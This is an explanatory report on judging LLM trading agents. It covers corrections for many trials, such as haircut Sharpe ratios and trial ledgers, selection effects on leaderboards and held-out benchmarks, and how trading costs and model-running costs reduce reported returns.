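### Haircuts and higher hurdles

Harvey and Liu offer a method that needs less information. It starts with the t-statistic, which is the average return divided by its standard error. This equals the yearly Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of years. The p-value is the probability that a worthless strategy would produce a t-statistic at least as far from zero as the one observed. Their example is a strategy with a yearly Sharpe ratio of 0.75 over twenty years, chosen from 200 independent tests.

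1. The t-statistic is 0.75 × √20 = 3.35.
2. For a single test, the p-value is 0.0008.
3. The probability that at least one of 200 worthless strategies would do this well is 1 − (1 − 0.0008)²⁰⁰, or about 0.15.
4. A single strategy with a p-value of 0.15 over twenty years would have a Sharpe ratio of 0.32.

Harvey and Liu call the fall from 0.75 to 0.32 a haircut. The correct haircut depends on the strength of the result, so the usual 50% is often wrong. After correcting for 50 tests, the Sharpe ratio of a strategy that buys stocks with high earnings relative to their price falls from 0.43 to 0.21. The ratio for a strategy that favours stocks less sensitive to the market falls only from 0.78 to 0.72.

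The haircut ratio is the Sharpe ratio that would be as surprising from a single test of a worthless strategy as the reported ratio is after many tests. It doesn't estimate how much of the reported ratio was luck, so it is not a forecast of live performance. For the median bank product in the last section, assuming 300 independent tests, the haircut ratio is about 0.68, more than twice the median live ratio.

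Anyone testing a set of strategies has to choose which kind of error to control. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false discovery. The false discovery rate is the expected share of discoveries that are false. Harvey and Liu apply both to six strategies with p-values of 0.005, 0.009, 0.0128, 0.0135, 0.045 and 0.06. Five pass at the 5% level if each is tested alone.

Bonferroni's method controls the family-wise error rate by multiplying each p-value by six, and only the first strategy remains significant. Holm's method controls the same rate but is less conservative. It multiplies the smallest p-value by six, the next smallest by five and so on, stopping at the first result that is not significant. Two strategies remain significant under Holm's method.

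A method by Benjamini, Hochberg and Yekutieli controls the false discovery rate. It multiplies each p-value by 6 × 2.45 and divides the result by the p-value's rank. The 2.45 is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6, and it allows for any correlation between the strategies. The method finds the largest p-value that passes after this adjustment and accepts that strategy along with every stronger one. The fourth-smallest p-value gives 0.0135 × 14.7 ÷ 4 = 0.0496, so the method accepts four strategies.

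Harvey and Liu prefer the false discovery rate for finance and would keep the family-wise error rate for cases like a space mission, where one failure is catastrophic. Their preference suits a fund that runs forty strategies and can absorb a few failures, but it makes less sense for a retail customer who gives one agent control of an account.

These methods can also produce a general hurdle. In 2016 Harvey, Liu and Heqing Zhu counted 316 factors proposed to explain stock returns, and argued that a new one needs a t-statistic of about 3 instead of the usual 2. A t-statistic of 3 corresponds to an annualized Sharpe ratio of 0.95 over ten years or 3 over one year. Harvey and Liu also express the hurdle as an average return. With twenty years of monthly data, 10% yearly volatility and 300 earlier tests, a strategy needs to average 7.4% a year to pass a test that controls the false discovery rate,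 compared with 4.4% if it were the only one tested.

### How severe should the correction be?

Some economists think these corrections are too harsh. Andrew Chen and Tom Zimmermann estimated in 2020 that publication bias accounts for only about 12% of the returns of published predictors. In *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?* (2023), Theis Jensen, Bryan Kelly and Lasse Pedersen concluded that most published factors can be replicated and work in new data covering 93 countries.

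Their best argument is that many published predictors have t-statistics far above 2. If the predictors were mostly lucky, their t-statistics would cluster just above 2, because luck rarely produces much higher values. In Harvey and Liu's own figures, the strategy that favours less market-sensitive stocks has a t-statistic of 7.29, and someone would have to test over a trillion worthless strategies to expect one result that high. Jensen and colleagues add that related factors support each other. If a dozen versions of the same idea all work, that is a reason to believe the thirteenth, whereas under Bonferroni's method the thirteenth is only one more test.

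Strict tests also miss good strategies. Suppose 100 independent trials over five years have the V that luck alone would produce, and returns are normally distributed. The best trial then needs a measured Sharpe ratio of about 1.87 to reach a DSR of 0.95. If all 100 strategies are worthless, the chance that the best one reaches 1.87 is about 0.15%, far below the 5% that the 0.95 might suggest. But a strategy with a true ratio of 1, which most funds would welcome, would reach 1.87 in only about one in 40 five-year records.

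How strict the correction should be depends mostly on how many of the ideas tried are real. Suppose researchers test 1,000 ideas, half of them real, and a real one has an 80% chance of reaching a t-statistic of 2. About 400 real ideas pass, along with 25 worthless ones. Raising the hurdle to 3 removes about 24 of the worthless ideas but loses about 190 of the real ones, which is a bad trade. If only ten of the 1,000 ideas are real, about eight real ideas and 50 worthless ones pass a hurdle of 2, while about four real ideas and three worthless ones pass a hurdle of 3.

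Published factors are probably closer to the first case. The researchers who proposed them usually had an economic reason for the idea, referees examined it, and other researchers can rebuild the factors from public data and test them in other countries and later years. Factors that hold up can still return less than originally claimed. *Backtesting and Validation* puts the returns that Jensen and colleagues found at 30% to 50% below the original claims, and most such figures leave out trading costs.

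A developer who tries prompts until one makes money is probably much closer to the second case. The developer didn't have to justify each variant, may not have saved the failures, and has no decades of data or foreign markets to check against. Chen and Zimmermann's evidence comes from results that outsiders can examine, so it gives little reason to relax the hurdle here. Over a six-month record, a t-statistic of 3 already requires an annualized Sharpe ratio of about 4.2.

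## Counting trials when AI agents and leaderboards do the searching

The corrections for many trials need an accurate count of the trials, which is harder to get when AI agents do the searching. Trials can build up in three places. An agent may test dozens of trading rules before it settles on one. Its developer may try many prompts, models and settings, each of which starts another search. If a leaderboard then ranks agents from many developers, journalists and customers will mostly look at the top one.

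The trial counts from these searches multiply. Suppose an agent tests 20 rules per run, its developer tries 12 versions of the agent, and a leaderboard lists 30 such agents, all on the same year of data. The top entry is then the best of 7,200 trials. If the trials were independent and none had any skill, the best would have an annualized Sharpe ratio of about 3.8. A reader who counted only the 30 entries would expect luck to produce about 2.1. Real trials overlap, so 3.8 is too high, but the reader can't tell by how much without knowing which rules and versions were tried before the agents reached the leaderboard.

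### Reruns and the developer's choices

Language models generate text partly at random, so the same agent can trade differently each time it runs. Careful researchers run an agent several times, each with a different random seed (the number that starts a program's random choices), and report the average. Repeated runs show how much the result varies, but they don't correct for having tried many versions of the agent, because every run uses the same market history.

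*Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a developer who combines four prompts with three memory settings and runs each of the 12 configurations five times, producing 60 records. If the developer picks the configuration with the best average, the choice is among 12 trials, but reporting the best single run means choosing among up to 60.

Averaging several runs of each configuration helps little. Suppose none of the 12 configurations has any skill. Over one year, market luck gives their Sharpe ratios a standard deviation of 1. For example, one prompt may happen to favour the stocks that rose. Randomness within the model adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each run. With one run each, the best configuration will have a Sharpe ratio of about 1.8 on average. Averaging five runs each lowers this only to about 1.7.

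*FinMem* (2023) introduced an early LLM trading agent with a layered memory and an adjustable risk setting. Its developers tested three settings on five stocks from October 2022 to April 2023: risk-seeking, risk-averse, and "self-adaptive", which becomes risk-averse after losses and risk-seeking after gains. For each stock, they reported the setting with the highest return in the test period, which was self-adaptive for four stocks and risk-seeking for Microsoft.

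The developers disclosed this choice. They also averaged five repeated trials and ran a significance test against the next-best agent, but as Xu and colleagues point out, neither step adjusts for picking the setting afterwards. The best of three independent settings with no skill would average a Sharpe ratio of about 1.2 over six months of data. *FinMem* reports a median ratio of 1.44 across the five stocks. The settings share the same news and model, so the true inflation is probably below 1.2, but they can still behave very differently. In a separate test on Tesla shares in the second half of 2022, the self-adaptive agent gained 54.7%, while the risk-seeking agent lost 19.4% and the risk-averse agent lost 12.5%.

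The developers also chose GPT-4-Turbo as the agent's language model largely because it did well in that Tesla test, which overlaps the main test period by almost three months. But they didn't always choose the setting with the highest return. They kept the agent retrieving five memories from each layer, although an agent that retrieved ten gained 79.4% in the Tesla test.

### An agent with a trial ledger

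An outsider can rarely reconstruct such choices later, so it helps if software records them as they happen. *What survives honest evaluation?*, by the independent researcher Eray Gençay, describes a system that does this for the agent's own search. The language model builds each strategy from a fixed list of ingredients, such as a stock's price change over the past year, and a few ways of turning them into a portfolio. It never writes code. One program backtests every strategy and records the result in a trial ledger. The model has no other way to test a strategy, so the number of trials and the spread of their results, which the DSR requires, come from the ledger rather than from anyone's memory.

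The main experiments used 453 large US stocks and included trading costs. The model received results only for the design period, 2017–2021, and Gençay kept 2022–2025 for a later test.

As a check, Gençay planted a strategy that knows each stock's return for the following day. Its Sharpe ratio was 34.7 in the design period and 51.5 in the later one. Its DSR was 1.00 and it passed the PBO test, since neither correction can detect information from the future. The only protection was that the agent couldn't have built this strategy, because the model's list of ingredients contained nothing from the future.

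Gençay then had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 propose 100 strategies, 99 of which were valid. A few comparison strategies brought the ledger to 102 trials. The best strategy was a contrarian one that re-ranked stocks monthly by a standard price indicator and unusual trading volume. Its Sharpe ratio in the design period was 1.69, compared with 1.15 for holding all the stocks in equal amounts. The luck threshold for the recorded trials was 1.21, which gave a DSR of 0.86, short of the 0.95 needed to pass. In the later period, the strategy's Sharpe ratio fell to 0.18. It earned 4.7% in four years, while buy-and-hold earned 40.8%.

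The verdict depended on how Gençay counted the trials. The 99 strategies used only 22 different combinations of ingredients. If the search had counted as 22 trials with the same spread, the threshold would have been about 0.93 and the DSR about 0.96, which would have passed. The later data support the stricter count, but four years of data leave a lot of uncertainty, with a 95% interval of −0.80 to 1.14 for the later Sharpe ratio.

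The probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) was only 0.01, too low to indicate a problem. PBO depends only on the winner's rank, and most of the other trials lost money, so the winner could stay near the top without being any good.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 did no better under the same procedure. It produced 80 valid strategies and searched more widely, with 39 combinations of ingredients, but its best strategy had a design ratio of only 0.44 and lost 29% in the later period.

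Gençay also repeated a shorter GPT-4.1 search five times, with 18 trials in each ledger. All five runs settled on the same family of volatility-breakout strategies. All five later returned between 26% and 33%, but none had a DSR above 0.29. As with JPMorgan's eight winning agents, their similar results add limited reassurance, because the same model was searching the same prices. Their later Sharpe ratios, between 0.59 and 0.70, were also close to buy-and-hold's 0.60.

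A method that rejects everything would be useless, so Gençay looked for a strategy it would approve. The test used 39 exchange-traded funds (ETFs) covering stocks, bonds, commodities, currencies and bitcoin, with a design period of 2007–2016 and a later period of 2017–2025. Gençay certified a strategy if the 95% interval for its Sharpe ratio in the later period lay entirely above zero.

| Strategy | Design Sharpe ratio | Later Sharpe ratio | Later return | Certified? |
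|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 fund | 0.42 | 0.85 | +249% | Yes |
| Equal mix of all 39 ETFs | 0.33 | 0.71 | +108% | Yes |
| Trend following | 0.42 | 0.49 | +55% | No |
| Gençay's own idea, fixed in advance | 0.34 | −0.15 | −13% | No |
| Agent's best find | 0.37 | −0.23 | −21% | No |
| Random weights | −0.57 | 0.55 | +23% | No |

Only the two passive holdings passed. This time the agent's find did have a high PBO, 0.80, which indicated likely overfitting. But the certification test favors passive holdings, because it checks whether a return was reliably above zero during nine years in which stocks rose strongly. It also tends to reject moderately good strategies. Nine years weren't enough to certify trend following, one of the best-documented patterns in finance.

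These results have other limitations. They come from a single author. The fixed, current stock list leaves out almost every company that failed or was taken over before the list was made. This bias makes active strategies look better, so their failure is more convincing. The restriction to price and volume data matters more, because the main attraction of a language model is that it can read news and company reports. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about agents that trade on text.

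The ledger also omits trials run before the search began. Gençay gave the model twenty hints to rotate through, including momentum, reversal and low volatility. These ideas come from decades of published research, and no ledger contains the trials behind them. Counting those trials would only have raised the threshold, so the rejected strategies would still have been rejected.

### Data the agent can't search

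Another approach is to limit the search and hold back the data used for the final score. In *Quant-Arena*, Qian, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave nine newer models the trading records of 3,042 Chinese stocks and asked each to write a program that picks stocks. A model could test at most five candidates on 2022–2023 data and then had to commit to one. They ran that program once on 2024 data, with trading costs. They repeated this for every level of reasoning effort that each model supports, for a total of 38 configurations.

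Thirteen of the 38 made money in 2024. Only one, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol at medium effort, beat the average stock, returning 18.4% against 17.1%. One narrow win in 38 attempts is weak evidence of skill, and the same model returned between −2.5% and 8.6% at its other four effort levels.

Qian and colleagues also ran every configuration without feedback from 2022–2023. When they compared each model's best result with and without it, the feedback added 10.4 points (out of 100) to the average score for the research years but only 5.7 points to the score for 2024. Almost half of the improvement disappeared on new data, even though the models had only five tries. Feedback raised the 2024 return for only four of the nine models.

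The ranking still involves some selection. The research years make up 30% of the total score, so a model can raise its score by fitting them. Qian and colleagues also represent each model by its highest-scoring effort level, which they could identify only after seeing the 2024 results. GPT-5.6 Terra had six levels and GLM-5.3 had two. Terra's scores varied by 14.5 points across its levels, compared with an 18.8-point gap between the best and worst models when each ran at its highest level.

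The 2024 data is also less strictly held out from developers than from their agents. An agent gets no feedback from that year, but its developer can read the published score, change the agent and submit again. The benchmark limits daily submissions, keeps failed runs on record and doesn't let anyone withdraw a result, so outsiders can at least count the attempts. Kepler-1, a proprietary strategy, scores 77.6, compared with 51.3 for the best model. It belongs to Einsia AI, the company behind the benchmark, so readers have reason to ask for its trial history before giving that score much weight.

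*Hard to Fool* (Zhang, 2026) describes a stricter system in which a language model proposes trading rules by filling in a structured form, and ordinary code decides whether to accept them. Zhang divides the data into three consecutive periods called discovery, validation and holdout.

1. The code refuses duplicates and near-duplicates, such as an earlier rule with one number changed. A budget of 50 trials therefore buys 50 reasonably different ideas.
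2. Each idea must pass every one of a set of tests on the discovery data, including a profit after costs and a profit if costs turn out higher than expected.
3. At most three survivors go on to the validation data, where the statistical test becomes stricter as the shortlist grows.
4. A person can then open the holdout once. The code writes a permanent receipt first, so a crash halfway through still uses up the holdout.

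The ledger records every proposal, refusal and crash. Each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the entry before it, so nobody can delete a failure without being detected.

In one case, the model proposed a rule that sold options on a Nasdaq-100 index fund on Mondays and Tuesdays. The options expired the same day, and the rule earned a small premium unless the fund fell. Its Sharpe ratio was 2.94 in discovery, 3.34 in validation and 0.26 in the holdout, so Zhang rejected it. The model found the rule in its thirteenth run, so the twelve earlier runs were part of the search too.

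The holdout covered only six months, so the measured Sharpe ratio has a standard deviation of about 1.4. A result as low as 0.26 would occur about 3% of the time if the rule's true ratio were 3, and about 30% of the time if it were 1. The holdout is therefore good evidence that the first two figures were inflated, but it doesn't prove that the rule is worthless.

Strict counting also let some bad rules through. In a test of 232 simple rules on ETFs, four passed discovery. They included buying after a 20-day rise and buying after a 20-day fall, and both worked because the market was rising. In another test, the only one of 138 ideas to pass used trading volume from the same period it was predicting.

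Two findings survived from about two dozen campaigns. If each campaign had a 5% chance of passing by luck, we would expect about one to do so. But one of the findings is probably too strong to be luck. Stocks with an unusually high share of off-exchange trading did worse afterwards in every year from 2021 to 2026, with t-statistics between −3.1 and −5.8. An independent check would be useful, because Zhang built the system and wrote the paper, and outsiders have to ask for the full campaign records.

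### The best entry on a leaderboard

Selection inflates pass rates as well as returns. Suppose 20 models are equally good, each with a 50% chance of completing any task, and a benchmark gives each model 100 tasks. The standard deviation of a score is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100), or 5 percentage points. The expected-maximum formula puts the best of 20 about 1.9 standard deviations above the average, so the top model will score about 59.5%. If every task paid $400, the top model would appear to earn $23,800, although its true expected earnings are $20,000. With 1,000 tasks, the top score would be about 53%.

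Rerunning the models on the same 100 tasks only partly helps, because a model that happens to suit those tasks will suit them every time.

The number of entries can be far larger than 20. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) cites the organisers of the ARC Prize, a contest in which programs solve abstract puzzles. They had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024 and acknowledged the risk of overfitting. If 10,000 independent entries all had a true pass rate of 50%, the best would score about 69% on average. The real entries overlapped heavily and differed in quality, so the actual inflation was probably much smaller.

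Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard that has let developers test several entries in private. The public puts questions to two anonymous models and votes for the better answer, and a statistical model turns the votes into scores. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies privately tested many variants and published a score only for the one they released. They identified 27 private variants from Meta before the Llama 4 launch.

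Singh and colleagues used a simulation to estimate how much testing several variants raises a score, but one passage puts the gain at about 100 points from 10 variants and another at about 50 points from 20. They also submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* calls the spread in the simulation arbitrary and puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes arrive. LMArena also says that the scores of the identical copies were within the margin of error, and that any developer may test as many variants as the site has capacity for. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation does not distinguish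 choosing a variant that is really better, which a benchmark should help with, from choosing one that got lucky.

A rough calculation supports LMArena on how much luck can inflate a score. With 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, a score has a standard deviation of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical variants would score about 14 points too high. The margins in Singh and colleagues' experiment imply a standard deviation nearer 10 points, so the best of 27 identical variants would score about 20 points too high. A gain of 100 points would require real differences between the variants.

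New votes only dilute the lucky pre-release votes. If a model has 3,000 votes and an 11-point bonus from luck at release, another 2,000 votes reduce the bonus to about 7 points. LMArena promised that if a developer tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrived. Discarding the pre-release votes would remove the bonus entirely.

The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first reply skipped what he saw as the main issue, which is that a company can test dozens of models, keep the best and quietly drop the rest. This matters even if luck adds only a few points, because private tests let a company find the variant that best suits voters' tastes, which may not be the best one for other work. Singh and colleagues also warn that the ranked version may not be the one customers can use. Several of them work at Cohere,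 which competes on the leaderboard, as they disclose. They recommend that the site permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, which would create a public trial ledger.

### Why reused image tests held up better

Machine-learning researchers worried about reused test sets long before there were trading agents. *The Ladder* (2015) describes complaints on Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests, that public leaderboard scores were higher than final scores. Kaggle limits this problem by splitting the test data in two. One part produces the public scores during the contest. Competitors get no feedback from the other part, which decides the winner.

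Two studies from 2019 found that reusing test sets did surprisingly little harm. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had used intensively for almost a decade. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on one and 11 to 14 on the other. The newest models lost the least accuracy, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old test images, the newest models should have lost the most, because they came after the most tuning. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they got almost exactly the old scores when they used only the easiest new images.

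In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle competitions. Even among the top submissions, the gap that overfitting might explain was typically below one percentage point of accuracy. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) shows competitions with much larger gaps, but some were chosen because their gaps were the largest, so they don't contradict the earlier result.

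The main difference between trading and image recognition is that luck is larger relative to skill in trading. On 10,000 images, the best of 1,000 classifiers that all have a true accuracy of 75% would score only about 1.4 percentage points above that. The classifiers that Recht and colleagues tested on ImageNet ranged from 21% to 83% in accuracy, so luck could hardly affect their overall ranking. By contrast, over a year of trading, the best of 1,000 worthless strategies would have a Sharpe ratio of about 3.3, well above almost any strategy's true ratio.

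The exceptions in the Kaggle data look more like trading. One competition had a public test set of only 90 examples, and another had about 4,000 examples from just seven people. In a third, the public and private data were of different kinds. A year of returns has similar problems, because a few large events can decide the result and next year's market may behave differently. Recht and colleagues could collect new images from the same source, but a trader's next year of returns comes from a market that other traders are changing.

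Benchmarks of agents doing office work or writing software fall in between. Real differences between models can be large, as they were for image classifiers, so a 30-point lead is unlikely to be luck. But a benchmark with 100 tasks is about as small as the Kaggle contest with 90 examples, and developers often advertise leads of only a few points, which could be luck.

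## Trading costs and the cost of running the agent

A complete trial ledger can still be misleading if its returns leave out trading costs. These costs depend mainly on how often an agent trades, so they reduce returns most when an agent reconsiders its whole portfolio every day or every few minutes. Running the model also costs money, an expense that a fixed trading rule doesn't have.

### From the decision to the fill

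Suppose an agent decides to buy 500 shares. At that moment the best price any buyer is offering is $19.99, and the best price any seller will accept is $20.01. The midpoint is $20.00, so the shares are worth about $10,000, and a simple simulator would fill the order at that price. A real order might go like this:

| Cost | What happens | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | The agent has to pay the seller's price, 1 cent above the midpoint | $5 |
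| Delay | Sellers raise their price by 1 cent while the model is deciding | $5 |
| Market impact | Only 300 shares are for sale at $20.02, and the other 200 cost $20.03 | $2 |
| Commission | The broker charges a fee | $1 |

The agent pays $13 (13 bp) more than in the simulation, and it will probably incur a similar extra cost when it sells. A commission-free broker eliminates only the cost in the last row.

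Delay can also help the agent, since the price might have fallen by a cent instead. On average it costs money only if other traders are acting on the same information, because the price then tends to move before the agent's order arrives. Nguyen and Pham (2026), in *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems*, estimate that each round of debate between agents takes one to three seconds, and that two rounds can cost 5 to 20 bp. That cost seems high for ordinary trading, since a stock with a daily volatility of 2% typically moves about 3 bp in six seconds, in either direction. The estimate is more plausible just after a surprise announcement.

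The experiment in *Agents Are Not Algorithms* varied how much the agents reasoned and how fast a simulated market moved. More reasoning helped the agents judge tenders, which are offers to trade a large block of shares at a fixed price. But the agents also tried to accept expired tenders and got stuck with shares they needed to sell. They could compete with a conventional algorithm when the model only judged the tenders and ordinary code did the selling.

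Some positions also cost money to hold. An investor who bets that a share price will fall (a short position) has to borrow the shares and pay the lender a fee. Crypto traders often use perpetual futures, contracts that follow an asset's price and never expire. One side regularly pays the other a fee called funding, which keeps the contract's price close to the asset's. If the rate is 0.01% every eight hours, the paying side loses about 11% of the position's value per year, or about 110% of the account if it holds ten dollars of contracts for each dollar in the account. Some simulated accounts charge no funding.

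### Turnover

Costs reduce a year's return as follows:

Net return = gross return − cost rate × turnover

Gross return is the return before costs, and the cost rate is the average cost per dollar traded. Turnover is the number of dollars traded per year for each dollar in the account.

An agent that invests its whole account every morning and sells everything before the market closes trades two dollars a day for each dollar it has, so its turnover is 504 over 252 trading days. If a round trip (a purchase and a sale) costs 10 bp, the cost rate is 5 bp and the yearly cost is 2,520 bp, or about 25 percentage points. At 20 bp per round trip, it is about 50 points. Nguyen and Pham give the same range for systems that trade daily. Because trading costs fall as the account shrinks, an account with no gross return would end the year down 22% at 10 bp a day and 40% at 20 bp.

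Costs can also reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose Agent A earns 12% before costs with a turnover of 200, and Agent B earns 9% with a turnover of 20. At 5 bp per dollar traded, A earns 2% after costs and B earns 8%.

### Market impact

A large order uses up the shares on offer at the best price, and other traders who notice the buying raise their prices. Studies of large orders in many markets have found that the price movement follows roughly a square-root law:

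Market impact ≈ Y × daily volatility × √(order size ÷ daily trading volume)

Y is a constant, usually close to 1, that researchers estimate from past trades. In this example, Y is 1, and the stock has a daily volatility of 2% (200 bp) and trades $500 million a day.

- A $10,000 order is 0.002% of the day's volume. The square root of 0.00002 is 0.0045, so the impact is about 0.9 bp, or 89 cents.
- A $25 million order is 5% of the day's volume. The square root of 0.05 is 0.22, so the impact is about 45 bp, or $112,000.

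The second order is 2,500 times larger and moves the price 50 times as far. (Both dollar figures are slightly too high, because the first shares in an order fill before the price has fully moved.)

Small investors can also have a large impact if they trade illiquid stocks. A $10,000 order in a stock with a volatility of 5% and only $200,000 of daily trading would cost about 112 bp each way. The law is an approximation that works poorly for tiny orders, where the spread matters more, and for orders close to a whole day's volume.

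### Breakeven cost and capacity

The breakeven cost is the cost per dollar traded at which a strategy's advantage falls to zero:

Breakeven cost = gross advantage over the benchmark ÷ turnover

Suppose a strategy beats its benchmark by 6 percentage points a year before costs, with a turnover of 60. Its breakeven cost is 600 bp ÷ 60 = 10 bp. If the spread, delay and commission take 4 bp, the strategy still beats its benchmark after costs as long as market impact is below 6 bp.

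Under the square-root law, the largest order the strategy can place without losing money is (6 ÷ 200)², or 0.09%, of daily volume. In the stock above, that is $450,000. If every order is a tenth of the account, the strategy breaks even at an account size of $4.5 million, which is its capacity.

This strategy makes no profit at its capacity of $4.5 million. Under the square-root law, total profit is largest at four ninths of capacity, or $2 million. Impact then costs 4 bp per dollar traded, and the remaining 2 bp produce 1.2% a year, or $24,000. A 6-point advantage in a backtest is therefore a poor guide to how much money anyone could make, unless the amount invested is also reported.

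Nguyen and Pham propose a similar calculation for systems in which several agents confer before trading. They halve the price improvement from conferring and call the result the coordination breakeven spread, which they expect to be a few basis points. By their rule, conferring is profitable only in stocks with a narrower spread. However, a single agent that placed the same orders would pay the same spread, so the rule makes sense only for extra trades that the discussion causes.

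### How costs shrink known anomalies

Trading costs also reduce the profits from anomalies, the stock-market patterns that academics have documented. In 2016, Robert Novy-Marx and Mihail Velikov estimated the profits from well-known anomalies after trading costs. When traded carefully, most anomalies that required replacing less than half of the portfolio each month still made money, but few that required more trading did. The daily trader above replaces its whole portfolio about 21 times a month. Novy-Marx and Velikov found that the most effective way to limit trading costs was to set a stricter standard for buying a stock than for keeping it, which avoids repeated trades in stocks near the cutoff.

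In 2023, Andrew Chen and Velikov accounted for both the bid-ask spread and the decline in returns after publication. They estimated that the average anomaly, out of 204, had an expected return of about 4 bp a month. For methods that combined many anomalies, the estimate was around 50 bp a month. These estimates leave out market impact.

McLean and Pontiff's post-publication return of 0.26% a month, before costs, shows why so little is left after trading costs. A portfolio that replaces 30% of its long positions and 30% of its short positions each month trades $1.20 for each dollar invested, so it breaks even at a cost of 26 ÷ 1.2, or about 22 bp, per dollar traded. Trades in the largest companies usually cost less than that, but trades in small companies, where many anomalies are strongest, often cost more.

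Andrea Frazzini, Ronen Israel and Tobias Moskowitz studied nearly a trillion dollars of real trades by one large institutional manager and found trading costs about a tenth as large as earlier studies had suggested. By their estimates, strategies based on company size, value and momentum remain profitable even with large sums invested.

The two sides largely measure different traders. Novy-Marx and Velikov's estimates assume a trader who accepts the quoted price. The institutional manager could split orders into small pieces and wait for other traders to accept its prices. Its records also include only the trades it chose to make, and it presumably avoided many expensive ones. The three researchers who used these records all had ties to AQR, an investment firm that sells strategies of this kind, but such records would be hard to obtain any other way.

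JPMorgan could probably trade almost as cheaply as that manager. A retail agent that buys immediately at the best available price is much more like the trader in Novy-Marx and Velikov's estimates, although its small orders in large companies barely affect prices.

### What agent benchmarks charge

Qu and Chen (2026), in *CLQT*, built one of the more detailed cost models for trading agents. Their backtest gives each agent a simulated $1 million to invest in large US companies, with 26 decision rounds, one every two weeks, from June 2025 to June 2026. The researchers can choose among four levels of cost, with the first three columns below in basis points per trade:

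| Tier | Spread | Commission | Slippage | Borrowing, per year | Impact model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Low (default) | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 30 bp | Square root |
| Medium | 3 | 1 | 2 | 50 bp | Square root |
| High | 5 | 2 | 5 | 100 bp | Almgren–Chriss |

Slippage is any other gap between the expected price and the actual one. Almgren–Chriss is a standard model for planning large orders. Borrowing didn't matter here because the agents couldn't take short positions.

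Qu and Chen compared the tiers using one model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In the low tier it paid $3,353 in trading costs, about a third of one percent of its starting balance. In the medium tier it paid $4,787, and its Sharpe ratio fell from 2.26 to 2.07. That drop is smaller than the standard deviation between repeated runs of the same agent, which was 0.42.

The high tier cost about 527 basis points of the account per round. The account lost about 75% in a year when an S&P 500 fund gained 27%. Qu and Chen say this tier is miscalibrated and needs to be fixed before anyone uses it.

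The problem seems to be in the impact model. In the table, the high tier's fixed charges add up to 12 bp per dollar traded. The agent replaced about 14% of its portfolio per round, so these charges would take only about 3 bp of the account, and almost all of the 527 bp must come from modeled impact. The square-root law gives an impact of only about 1 bp for a $20,000 order in a stock with 2% volatility and $1 billion of daily trading. The recorded costs total $411,154, too little to explain a loss of about $750,000, so there may be a second error.

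The low tier is probably about right for this portfolio. Qu and Chen checked its spread and commission against simulated orders in a broker's paper-trading account. Simulated orders can't move the market, so the check didn't cover market impact, but impact should be tiny for a $1 million account that holds some of the largest US companies. A $10 billion fund couldn't rely on the same figures.

It also helps to let the agent take costs into account, instead of subtracting them afterwards. When Qu and Chen switched off the cost-modelling part of the system, the agent's trading costs rose by about 10%.

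Other researchers use simpler charges. *The Price of Thought* (Chen and Wang, 2026) charges 10 bp per dollar traded and repeats its calculations at 5, 20 and 50 bp. Xu and colleagues report that MarketSenseAI, a stock-picking system, deducts 5 bp per trade. The backtests in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (2025) include a flat commission.

Many studies don't deduct trading costs from their returns. Of the nineteen main studies that *Agentic Trading* (2026) audited, only one reports an explicit cost model. Nguyen and Pham note that two of the most striking results in the field, a 405% return over three years for HedgeAgents and 114% for FinCon, are before costs. It can even be hard to tell whether a benchmark includes costs. Nguyen and Pham say that StockBench does, but Qu and Chen say that it doesn't.

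### TradingAgents before and after costs

TradingAgents uses seven LLM agents in the roles of staff at a trading firm. Its developers reported Sharpe ratios between 5.60 and 8.21 on Apple, Alphabet and Amazon shares from January to March 2024. In *The Alpha Illusion* (2026), Ye and colleagues ran the system on five stocks over one year. Xu and colleagues report that this run had a portfolio Sharpe ratio of 0.43 before costs and 0.22 after.

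Less than one full round trip a week could cause a fall like this. If the portfolio's volatility was 20% a year, a drop of 0.21 in the Sharpe ratio corresponds to about 4.2 points of annual return, which is the cost of 42 full round trips at 10 bp each.

One year is too short for either 0.43 or 0.22 to be strong evidence of the system's skill. The gap between them is more reliable, because both figures come from the same market history. But Xu and colleagues warn that outsiders can't use the published results to recompute the portfolio's ratio or account for all of the costs.

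### Paying for the model

An agent's model also costs money each time it makes a decision. To compare this with trading costs, Chen and Wang express it as a share of the account:

Model cost in basis points = 10,000 × model cost ÷ account size

Unlike commissions, the cost of running the model doesn't depend on how much money the agent manages. Nguyen and Pham estimate that a seven-agent system costs $0.50 to $2.00 per daily decision, or $126 to $504 over a trading year. Chen and Wang's system scored 100 stocks with four requests a day to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, at about half a cent per request, so a year of scoring cost about $5.

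| Account | $5 a year | $126 a year | $504 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.5% | 12.6% | 50.4% |
| $10,000 | 0.05% | 1.3% | 5.0% |
| $100,000 | 0.005% | 0.13% | 0.5% |
| $1,000,000 | 0.0005% | 0.01% | 0.05% |

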